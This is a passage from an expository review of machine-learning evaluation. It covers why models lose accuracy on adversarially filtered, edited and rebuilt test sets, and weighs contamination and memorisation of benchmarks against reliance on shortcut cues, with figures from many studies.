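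Distribution shift doesn't explain the drop either. Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training and test items the same way, so the filtered test set is IID for a model trained on the filtered data. Removing items that models predict easily can therefore cause a 30-point drop on its own.

Le Bras and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that annotation artefacts had inflated the original scores. Some evidence supports this, since a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypothesis scored 72.0% on the original data and 48.5% on the filtered data. The filter, AFLite, therefore removed many items that models could solve without reading the premise. But an item can be predictable because it contains an artefact or because it is easy, and AFLite doesn't distinguish between the two. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove genuinely easy items.

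The human scores that Le Bras and colleagues report fit this concern. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering, so RoBERTa went from about 4 points above people to about 15 below. The researchers calculated both human scores from the five labels that workers had originally given each item, not from a new test, so the fall means that those workers agreed less about the items that remained.

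The size of the drop also depends on which model supplies the numbers in the first step. RoBERTa scored 78.9% after filtering with an older, weaker model, 71.4% after filtering with BERT, and 62.6% after filtering with RoBERTa itself. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, AFLite reduced the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then a leading image classifier, from 84.4% to 63.5%. Training on a random sample the same size as the filtered training set reduced it only to 78.8%.

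Bowman notes that AFLite avoids the worst case, a guaranteed score of zero, because it uses weak classifiers to select what to remove. He argues that it can still distort scores by an arbitrary amount, in a way unrelated to the skill the dataset is meant to test.

### Eighteen adversaries and unstable rankings

Phang and colleagues tested how much the choice of adversary matters. They adapted AFLite to filter only the test items, not the models' training data. They used 18 models as adversaries on four datasets: SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. They then tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

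Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for every model except a few of the weakest. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but no model scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest adversary.

The models' ranking changed with the adversary. Almost every model fell several places when the adversary came from the same pretrained model as it did, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom of the ranking. We would expect this pattern from the example of models A and B.

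Phang and colleagues also offer a milder interpretation of the unstable rankings. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest adversaries left items so difficult that all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, close enough for a few lucky answers to move a model several places. On the two common-sense datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. A later version of the study, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022), adds a third method, in which a program called TextFooler alters existing items, and reports unstable rankings there too.

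Five workers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and the datasets' makers kept an item only if at least three agreed. Phang and colleagues' most damaging finding is that the stronger the adversary, the less the workers had agreed about the items that survived the filter. The researchers could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

When a test is built from a model's errors, the share of mislabelled items should rise as models improve. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 items have the wrong label, and that a model answers all 20 correctly but is marked wrong. If the model appears to make 100 errors in total, a test made of those errors will contain 20% mislabelled items, compared with 2% in the original set. If a stronger model also answers the 20 items correctly but appears to make only 40 errors in total, half of the items in its test will be mislabelled.

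Some items have no single right answer. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would probably say it doesn't, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does. Bowman and Dahl cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that about 20% of items across several inference datasets were significantly ambiguous. On such items even a perfectly careful person will sometimes disagree with the majority and be marked wrong. Bowman concludes that someone could collect these disagreements into a test on which a careful person scores 0%.

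Adversarial NLI is partly protected from this problem because other people checked each model error before it entered the test. But Bowman warns in his talk that common interfaces for collecting adversarial items make it easy to count subjective cases as model errors.

### Splitting a score by difficulty

If a hard test differs from an ordinary one only in having more difficult items, it should be possible to correct for the difference. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, show how. Let p(h) be the share of items with difficulty h, and R(h) the model's accuracy on those items. The overall score is then

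R = Σₕ p(h) · R(h), summing over all levels of difficulty.

The makers of a hard test can change p(h) without changing the model's accuracy at any level. The table gives an invented example.

| Difficulty | Model's accuracy | Share of the original test | Share of the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 20% |
| Medium | 75% | 30% | 30% |
| Hard | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall score | | 83.5% | 61.5% |

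The model scores 22 points lower on the hard test, although its accuracy on each kind of item is the same in both tests. Weighting the three accuracies from the hard test by each kind's share of the original test gives the original score of 83.5%.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tried this with three image collections, including CIFAR10, which consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. They measured each image's difficulty by the average error of a set of existing models. To make a harder dataset, they combined ordinary images with an equal number of the most difficult images from the held-out data.

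A convolutional network trained and tested on the original CIFAR10 images scored 77%, while the same kind of network trained and tested on the harder collection scored 69%. The second network scored 76.7% on the original images, so nearly all of the eight-point difference came from the mix of test items. The paper's formula, applied to the second network's accuracies on the harder test, gave an estimate of 76.4% for the original test, close to the measured 76.7%.

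The correction helps explain why a simpler network's score fell from 43.2% on the original collection to 26.6% on the harder one. The network trained on the harder collection scored 33.8% on the original images, close to the formula's estimate of 33.6%. So 9.4 points of the 16.6-point drop came from a real loss of accuracy after training on the harder mix, and the other 7.2 came from the harder test.

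The correction works only if the items at each difficulty level h are distributed the same way in the hard test as in the original test, so that p(x | h) is the same in both for every item x. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues broke this condition slightly in one version by choosing equal numbers of difficult images from each class. For a simple network that classified pictures of clothing, the formula then gave an estimate of 78.8%, while the actual score was 75.0%.

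Most of the tests in this report violate the condition much more severely. If a test consists only of items that model A gets wrong, A's accuracy is zero at every level of difficulty, and no reweighting can recover its original 90%. HANS and the contrast sets consist of newly written or edited sentences, which may not resemble ordinary items of equal difficulty. Researchers need another way to measure how much of the gap on these tests comes from difficulty.

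### A rebuilt ImageNet

Selection can lower scores even when nobody is trying to make a test harder. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model they tested scored lower on the new sets, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

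Models may have scored lower on the new test sets because researchers had tuned them to the original sets over many years. Recht and colleagues consider this unlikely because the models ranked in almost the same order on the new sets, and the best models' scores fell the least. If tuning had produced the progress on the original sets, the newest models' scores should have fallen the most.

They suspected the way people had cleaned the data. To build ImageNet, its makers downloaded photographs and showed them to online workers, who picked out those that matched a label such as "goldfish". The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues made three new ImageNet test sets from a single pool of photographs, each with a different rule for choosing images, and the images in all three are correctly labelled.

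| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule changed average accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding one early network and a few built to match it.

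Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how a change in difficulty could produce this pattern. Let each image have a difficulty drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let each classifier have a skill s. If the chance of a correct answer depends in a certain smooth way on skill minus difficulty, then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 1, μ = 0 and σ = 1, accuracy is 76%. Raising μ to 0.5 lowers it to 64%. All classifiers lose accuracy, their order stays the same, and no shortcut is involved. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and not as the true explanation.

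The first new test set had about the same selection frequency as the original (0.73 compared with 0.71), but accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of this drop to noise in the measurements of selection frequency.

One argument for this view uses two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they are still fair, and ten more flips would almost certainly show it.

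The same thing happened with the photographs. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection frequency from about ten workers. The photographs in the pool were on average less clear than ImageNet's, because ImageNet's makers had already removed unclear ones. A photograph from the pool with a frequency of 0.75 was therefore more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same frequency to be an unclear image that had scored high by chance.

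In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues work out what such matching produces. With n workers per image, the new test set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool, with weights

n / (n + α + β) and (α + β) / (n + α + β),

where α and β describe the spread of frequencies in the pool. With n = 10 and α = β = 2, about 29% of the new set follows the distribution of the unfiltered pool. More workers reduce this share but never remove it completely.

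Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original test images and 80.7% for the rebuilt ones, so the new images were less clear to people. After they corrected for this difference, the drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to an estimated 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. About 8 points, or more than two thirds of the drop, came from an unintended flaw in the selection.

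Eight points is almost as much as the model lost on the film-review contrast sets, so a drop of that size is hard to interpret without knowing whether people also find the new items harder.

### People on the same items

If selection fully explained the gap, the gap should disappear when nobody uses a model to choose the items, or people should lose about as much as models do. The contrast sets are a good test of this because Gardner and colleagues deliberately kept models out of the editing and measured human scores on four of their ten datasets.

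| Dataset | People, original items | People, edited items | People's drop | Model's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

On average, people lost 2.9 points and models lost 11.1, so greater difficulty and faulty labels seem to explain only a small part of the models' drop.

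The human scores came from Gardner and colleagues themselves, although none of them answered items they had written. They knew the tasks and the purpose of the edits far better than ordinary readers would. Their scores are therefore good evidence that the edited items have clear and correct answers, but weaker evidence that the items are no harder for other people.

The human samples were also small. For each dataset, people answered at least 100 original items and one edited version of each. With 100 items and a score of about 94%, the 95% margin of error is nearly five points either way. The true human drop on IMDb could be several points, and the figures for PERSPECTRUM don't clearly separate people from the model. The main evidence is that people's scores fell less than the model's on all four datasets.

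Quoref is the least clear case. People lost less than half as many points as the model, but they started much closer to a perfect score. Their shortfall from 100 grew about 2.4-fold, from 4.8 to 11.6 points, while the model's grew about 1.5-fold, from 29.5 to 44.6. On the other three datasets, the model's shortfall grew by the larger factor. Some of the drop on Quoref may therefore come from edited items that are harder for everyone.

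Some selection remains in the contrast sets, because experts decided what to edit. Bowman and Dahl warn that experts tend to write items about phenomena that researchers already study, which include models' known weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for contrast sets made long after a dataset's release, because the people writing them may already know how existing models fail.

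For two of the datasets, however, selection should have made the gap smaller. Gardner and colleagues mention that DROP and Quoref were built using models to filter out easy questions. The original test sets were therefore selected for failure, at least against older models, while the edits were not. Models still lost many points on both, and they lost more on DROP than on any of the other nine datasets.

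### Human scores on adversarial tests

Jia and Liang's results on SQuAD show how much of the drop in scores comes from selection. Choosing the worst distracting sentence instead of a random one lowered scores by about 10 points for both people and models. Selection makes people look fragile too, but it doesn't explain why even a random sentence lowered the models' scores by about 29 points and people's by only 3.4.

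Human scores on some other adversarial tests are harder to use because the test's makers also selected items that people get right. Suppose a model and a group of people each get 900 of 1,000 items right, with independent errors. People will correctly answer about 90 of the 100 items the model gets wrong. If the makers keep only those 90 items, the model scores 0% and the people score 100%, although both scored 90% on the full set. Keeping only the items that the model gets right and people get wrong would reverse the scores.

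Adversarial NLI comes close to this example because other people had to confirm each of the model's errors. So does ImageNet-A, because Hendrycks and colleagues picked clear photographs by hand from those that fooled their networks. Their high estimate of human accuracy shows that people can recognise these pictures, but not that people would beat the networks by a similar margin on unselected photographs.

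HANS has neither problem, because its items come from templates. The online workers scored similarly on its two halves, which is therefore better evidence that people don't share BERT's weakness.

Recht and colleagues found something similar for CIFAR-10 in a small preliminary experiment, which compared people's accuracy on the original and new images that were hardest for models. The average person's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets. By contrast, Engstrom and colleagues found that the images in the rebuilt ImageNet were less clear to people as well.

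### Fair comparisons between people and models

People and models can also score differently because of how researchers tested them. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) borrows psychology's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. A system may fail a test because a superficial constraint keeps it from showing what it knows. Firestone argues that a comparison is "species-fair" only if such constraints are equal for both sides.

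People probably can't see the tiny amount of noise that Goodfellow and colleagues added to an ImageNet photograph, so they may resist it because their eyesight is limited, not because they understand the picture better than a model does. This argument is weaker for the film reviews, since people can read every word that the experts changed.

Human scores also depend on which people are tested. On HANS, linguists scored 21 points higher than online workers, more than three times the largest human drop on the contrast sets. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* observes that critics examine machines' performance sceptically but pay little attention to how researchers chose and scored the people. It warns against "anthropofabulation", measuring machines against an inflated idea of human competence.

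Vision researchers have proposed rules for better comparisons between humans and machines. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn that investigators' human point of view can bias how they interpret a machine's results. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends designing studies around the differences between people and algorithms. People get tired, for instance, and can't set aside what they already know about the world, while an algorithm has only the skills it gained in training.

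Gardner and colleagues' design avoids some of these problems because it compares human and model scores on the edited items with their respective scores on the originals. Tiredness or unclear instructions would lower human scores on both sets, so the effects would largely cancel out. The effect of general knowledge may not cancel out, because it could help people more on the edited items than on the originals. In that case, people would maintain their scores on the edited items, while a model that had learned only the dataset's usual patterns would fail.

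## The view that familiar test sets have been memorised

A gap can also arise because the IID score is too high. Many well-known test sets are on the web, so a language model may have seen the questions and answers in training, which researchers call contamination. On this view, new or altered items show the model's real ability.

A shortcut, such as answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not", works on any item from the same distribution, including new ones. A memorised answer helps only with the item it belongs to. Contamination therefore breaks the independence that Langford's guarantee requires, while a model that uses a shortcut can have a perfectly valid IID score. The two explanations make different predictions:

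| Comparison | If the model memorised items | If the model uses a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| New items written the same way | Score falls | Score holds |
| Old items with the cue removed | Score holds if the model still recognises them | Score falls |
| Old items that were in the training data, against old items that were not | Model does better on the first group | No difference |

Contrast sets can't separate memorisation from reliance on shortcuts. A model that has memorised a film review's label may repeat it for the edited version, and a model that relies on words left unchanged by the experts who edited it will make the same mistake.

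Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the test items and always answers those correctly, and that its accuracy on all other items, old or new, is a. Its score on the old test is then m + (1 − m)·a, which is m(1 − a) higher than its score on new items. If the model has memorised 30% of the test, its score rises by 12 points when a is 60%, but by only 1.5 points when a is 95%.

Memorised test items can't explain some of the gaps described earlier. Szegedy and Goodfellow and their colleagues fooled digit-reading networks that had trained only on the dataset's training images. BERT scored far below chance on half of HANS, which an inflated MNLI score would not explain.

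### Test items in the training data

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text for training language models. It classed 27.7% of the items in MMLU, a popular exam-style test of knowledge, as contaminated, along with 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

Some models can recite test items, which is better evidence of memorisation than the items' presence in the training data alone. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a test of 500 real software problems. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three reproduced the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI has stopped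 reporting scores on this test.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a probe of four openly available models that had not yet been trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the test's next questions in order, with the correct answers, and in one case reproduced the misspelling "examble". Across all its outputs, it recited 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9.1% and 0.8%.

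The researchers then marked every recited item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This adjustment exaggerates the effect for the items it covers, because a model could have solved many of the recited problems without having seen them. However, it misses any item that a model remembers but did not recite.

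*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures the effect directly. Researchers trained a small model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six entire tests. It averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest, its score rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, so it still failed most of the time on problems it had trained on. A version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples averaged 61.2% across the six tests.

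Memorisation can also cause failures on edited items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites work by Schaeffer and Räuker on Kimi K3.1, a model that sometimes stated requirements found only in a coding test's hidden grading program. When they edited a task to contradict such a requirement, the model kept following the old one. On 89 other coding tasks, small changes to the instructions or starting code lowered a related model's score from 83.8% to 68.0%. This drop is about as large as a typical drop on the contrast sets, but some of it could have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder, and there is no human comparison to rule this out.

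### Fresh copies of old tests

The most direct check for inflation is to write a new test just like the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers matched the old test's number of solution steps and size of answers, then checked in three ways that the new problems were comparable:

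- Shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing gives 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two early language models, which they believed had not seen GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, from 43.7% on the old problems to 35.7% on the new ones. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families also did worse on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time scored about the same or slightly better. GPT-4o went from 93.1% to 92.9%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89.5% to 89.0%, and Claude 3 Opus from 80.2% to 82.4%.

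Mistral's largest model, Mistral Large, was also an exception, scoring 85.3% and 85.4%. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

Zhang and colleagues also doubt that contamination accounts for all the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more points, as one would expect if they had been trained on it, but the relationship was loose. One Mistral-based model lost 7.2 points although it assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models' training data included a few of the test's problems, yet these models lost almost no points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training problems that resemble the test, or kept whichever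 version of a model scored best on it.

In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to stronger models and harder problems. They had GPT-5 turn each existing problem into a program that generates new versions and computes their answers. For a question about how many apples Alice has left after giving some to Bob, the program picks new names and numbers and does the subtraction. Experts checked and accepted all 220 competition-level items. The table shows average accuracy for 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

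| Test | Old problems | New versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9 | 95.2 | +0.4 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3 | 57.3 | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2 | 72.1 | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5 | 70.3 | −14.2 |

All 16 models lost points on both AIME sets. Difficulty doesn't seem to be the cause, because Beyond-AIME is harder and scores on it hardly changed. Beyond-AIME is also much less widely used than AIME. GSM8K has circulated the most, but models that can solve 95% of such problems can gain little from remembering them. By the formula above, the drops would correspond to memorising about 48% of the AIME 2024 problems and 25% of those from AIME 2025.

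These results are the best evidence that memorisation still inflates the scores of strong models, but they come from only 30 problems per contest year. The margins of error that Cheng and colleagues report reflect differences between models, not chance differences in which problems the contest contained. In the two failures they describe in detail, a model carried over a feature of the original solution, such as a square grid, to an altered version of the problem where it no longer applied. This could come from remembering the original problem or from a habit learned from many similar ones. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that contamination can't be confirmed without examining the training data.

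### Near copies

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found these near copies for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the programming contest site Codeforces. Developers usually filter out test items by looking for matching strings of text, but no standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these near copies.

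They then trained Olmo 3 on near copies of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half and by the same amount on the other half. It did not improve on a related test of detective stories, although this is weak evidence because its scores there were close to chance. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed in near copies at the rate they had estimated for real training data. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half of MuSR that had not been copied than the same models trained without the copies.

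Memorised answers can't explain an improvement on the other half. The models must have learned something that applies across MuSR items, which could be a real skill, a shortcut or some of each. A newly written test in the same style, as GSM1k is for GSM8K, would not expose this kind of gain, because scores on it would rise too.

### Inference without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested both explanations on natural language inference. They deleted words that a person would need to answer correctly and measured how much of a model's performance remained. Without nouns, for instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" becomes "The was paid by the". If a model still gives the right answer, it may have recognised the damaged item from training, or it may be using a remaining cue, such as "not" in the hypothesis.

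They measured the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

R = 100 · (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c),

where s_clean is the score on intact items, s_pert the score on damaged ones, and c the score from guessing. A model that loses nothing has R = 100, and one that falls to chance has R = 0. On MNLI, for example, RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact items and 72.8% without nouns. Guessing gives 33.3%, so R is 39.5/54.5, or 72%.

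Damaged text also makes language models favour a single answer. When nouns were removed, one model gave the same answer to at least 96% of the items in three datasets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where they could by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps 22% of its MNLI performance by raw accuracy and 49% after correction.

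The table compares eight language models and RoBERTa on MNLI and on Adversarial NLI, whose writers had tried to fool a model.

| Model | MNLI, intact | MNLI, R without nouns | Adversarial NLI, intact | Adversarial NLI, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
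| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Grok 4.7 reasons before it answers. The other models answer directly and keep 36% to 72% of their performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. Size makes little difference, as the two OLMo models show.

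The contrast between the datasets does not show that shortcuts are the cause, because the datasets also differ in other ways. For example, items in Adversarial NLI seem to depend more on specific details. When numbers were deleted, four of the models kept at least 96% of their performance on MNLI but only 65% to 71% on Adversarial NLI.

### Three checks for contamination

Memorisation could explain the contrast if the models had seen more of MNLI than of Adversarial NLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign of this in three checks.

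In the first check, Qwen3.8-27B had to supply a word hidden from each item. When the word appeared nowhere else in the item, the model recovered it about as often for Adversarial NLI (27% to 34%) as for MNLI (29%). The second check uses the probability that a model assigns to an item's least likely words, which tends to be higher for text the model has seen. For OLMo 3 32B, this measure was highest on two rounds of Adversarial NLI, but Qwen3.8-27B showed no such pattern.

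For the third check, they searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact 13-word matches. They found matches for the premises of about 72% of the items in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI, whose passages come from Wikipedia, but for only 21% of MNLI items. If exposure to the text made models robust, they should have done better on Adversarial NLI.

Items with a premise in the training data did not hold up better than other items either. In 80 comparisons across models, datasets and types of damage, seven showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and the average difference was close to zero.

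This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it may seem. A model that has seen a premise on Wikipedia hasn't necessarily seen the hypothesis or the label. Long hypotheses turned up in the training data only 10 to 18 times per dataset, too few for a reliable comparison. An exact search also misses the near copies that Spiesberger and colleagues found to be common.

### Evidence for shortcuts

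To test the other explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on only the words of the hypothesis. It got 54.3% of MNLI items right. If models rely on cues in the hypothesis, damaging the items that this classifier can solve should lower their accuracy less than damaging the other items.

When nouns were removed, three of the open models lost fewer points on the items that the classifier could solve than on the rest. For OLMo 3 32B, the difference was 7.5 points. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, the pattern reversed, and all three models lost 2 to 4 points more on the items that the classifier could solve. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes function words such as "not" and "no", which are among the strongest cues in MNLI. The pattern was weak or absent in the other models, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the solvable items when nouns were removed.

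The most direct evidence comes from 368 new items. Their premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, so none of the models can have seen them. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses. For 168 items, they followed MNLI's original instructions and examples, and 39% of the resulting contradictions contain a negation word. For another 148, they were told to avoid the best-known cues, and none of those contradictions contains a negation word. The remaining 52 items pair old and new versions of sentences from Wikipedia articles.

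If models had held up on MNLI only because they had memorised it, the two styles should give similar results. They did not.

| Model | Intact cue-free items, accuracy | R without nouns, MNLI style | R without nouns, cue-free | R with only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | R with only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
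| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free items. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. The first difference is small for some models, and with about 150 items in each style, a four-point difference could easily be chance. The second difference is larger, at 12 to 26 points.

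The reversal may have a second cause. Negation is part of a sentence's meaning as well as a cue, so a careful reader would also get the item wrong if "The actor did not pay the doctor" lost its "not". The noun-free results are harder to explain this way, especially since models again lost fewer points on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the other MNLI-style items. The difference was 11 to 28 points, and it was statistically clear for seven of the eight models.

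Shortcuts therefore explain the results on these inference tests better than memorisation does, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis can't rule out that GPT-4o and the other models with undisclosed training data have memorised MNLI.

### Using a cue without needing it

The same experiment counts against a strong version of the shortcut view. The models scored 93% to 98% on intact items without the known cues. They can use a shortcut when the text is too damaged to understand, but they don't depend on it when the sentence is intact. BERT, by contrast, got almost everything wrong on HANS when word overlap was misleading.

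However, the cue-free items leave out the known cues, while half of the HANS items have a cue that indicates the wrong answer. A model could do well without a cue and still follow it when it is misleading. The new items are also easier than MNLI, since the same models scored 98% to 100% on the intact MNLI-style ones. The instructions ruled out only the best-known cues, so others, such as word overlap, may remain.

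A model may also still score well on damaged items because it has knowledge of the subject. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested six models on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages. They report results without the passages for five of the models, which kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on the yes-or-no questions. A classifier trained on the questions' wording did no better than always giving the more common answer. The researchers found no sign of memorisation and think biomedical knowledge is the most likely reason.

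The labels on the new items are a weak point. None of the fourteen volunteers who checked them was a native English speaker, and most items had only one annotator. The volunteers' labels matched the intended answer on 85.6% of the generated items. The researchers kept only items on which every label matched the intended answer and nobody had reported a problem, which removed many bad items but also some difficult ones.

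Grok 4.7 is the only reasoning model in the study, and the only model that kept nearly as much of its performance on Adversarial NLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). Reasoning might reduce reliance on cues, but the researchers tested Grok on only 400 items per task and could not correct its scores for a preference for one answer. That correction more than doubled DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure on MNLI. On the new items, Grok also did better without nouns when the hypotheses were in MNLI's style.

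## Whether different training closes the gap

If the training data and training objective cause the gap, changing them should close it. Researchers have added training items on which a shortcut fails, replaced the average loss with other objectives, and trained networks on adversarially altered inputs. Most of these changes raise scores on the kind of difficult item they target. It is less clear how much they lower IID accuracy and whether the improvement carries over to other difficult tests.

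### Edited items as training data

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to rewrite IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The rewritten reviews resemble contrast sets, but the researchers used them for training as well as testing.

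If most reviews of horror films are negative, the word "horror" predicts a negative label. A worker who rewrites a negative horror review as a positive one will usually leave that word in place. More generally, if a cue that workers leave alone matches the label in 80% of the originals, it matches in only 20% of the rewritten versions. It then matches in half of the combined data, so relying on it doesn't lower the average loss.

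The table shows the accuracy of a small network that reads text in both directions.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| Rewritten | 62.5 | 89.1 |
| Both | 81.7 | 92.0 |

Training on both ordinary and rewritten reviews removed a gap of almost 24 points and slightly raised the IID score. But a network trained only on rewritten reviews (middle row) did badly on ordinary ones, so the rewritten reviews evidently have patterns of their own.

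BERT lost less than the small network on the rewritten reviews, but it lost more than 30 points on SNLI inference items with a rewritten premise. Training BERT on the combined data improved its scores on all the test sets. The edits also made the hypothesis alone much less useful for predicting the label. A network that read only hypotheses got 69% of ordinary items right, but after training on the combined hypotheses it did about as well as guessing.

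In all these tests, the same pool of workers produced the training edits and the test edits under the same instructions. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) looked for benefits outside such tests. They trained RoBERTa on three sets: 1,700 original SNLI items, the same items plus their edited versions (8,300 in all), and 8,300 unedited SNLI items.

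On MNLI, which covers other kinds of text, training on the edited set gave higher accuracy than training on the 1,700 originals, but no higher than training on the ordinary set of equal size. On HANS, accuracy stayed below 3%. Another test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation word without changing the meaning. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on the edited set than after training on either of the other sets. Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits strengthened the association between negation and contradiction. Adding or removing a negation was one of the common edits Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had listed.

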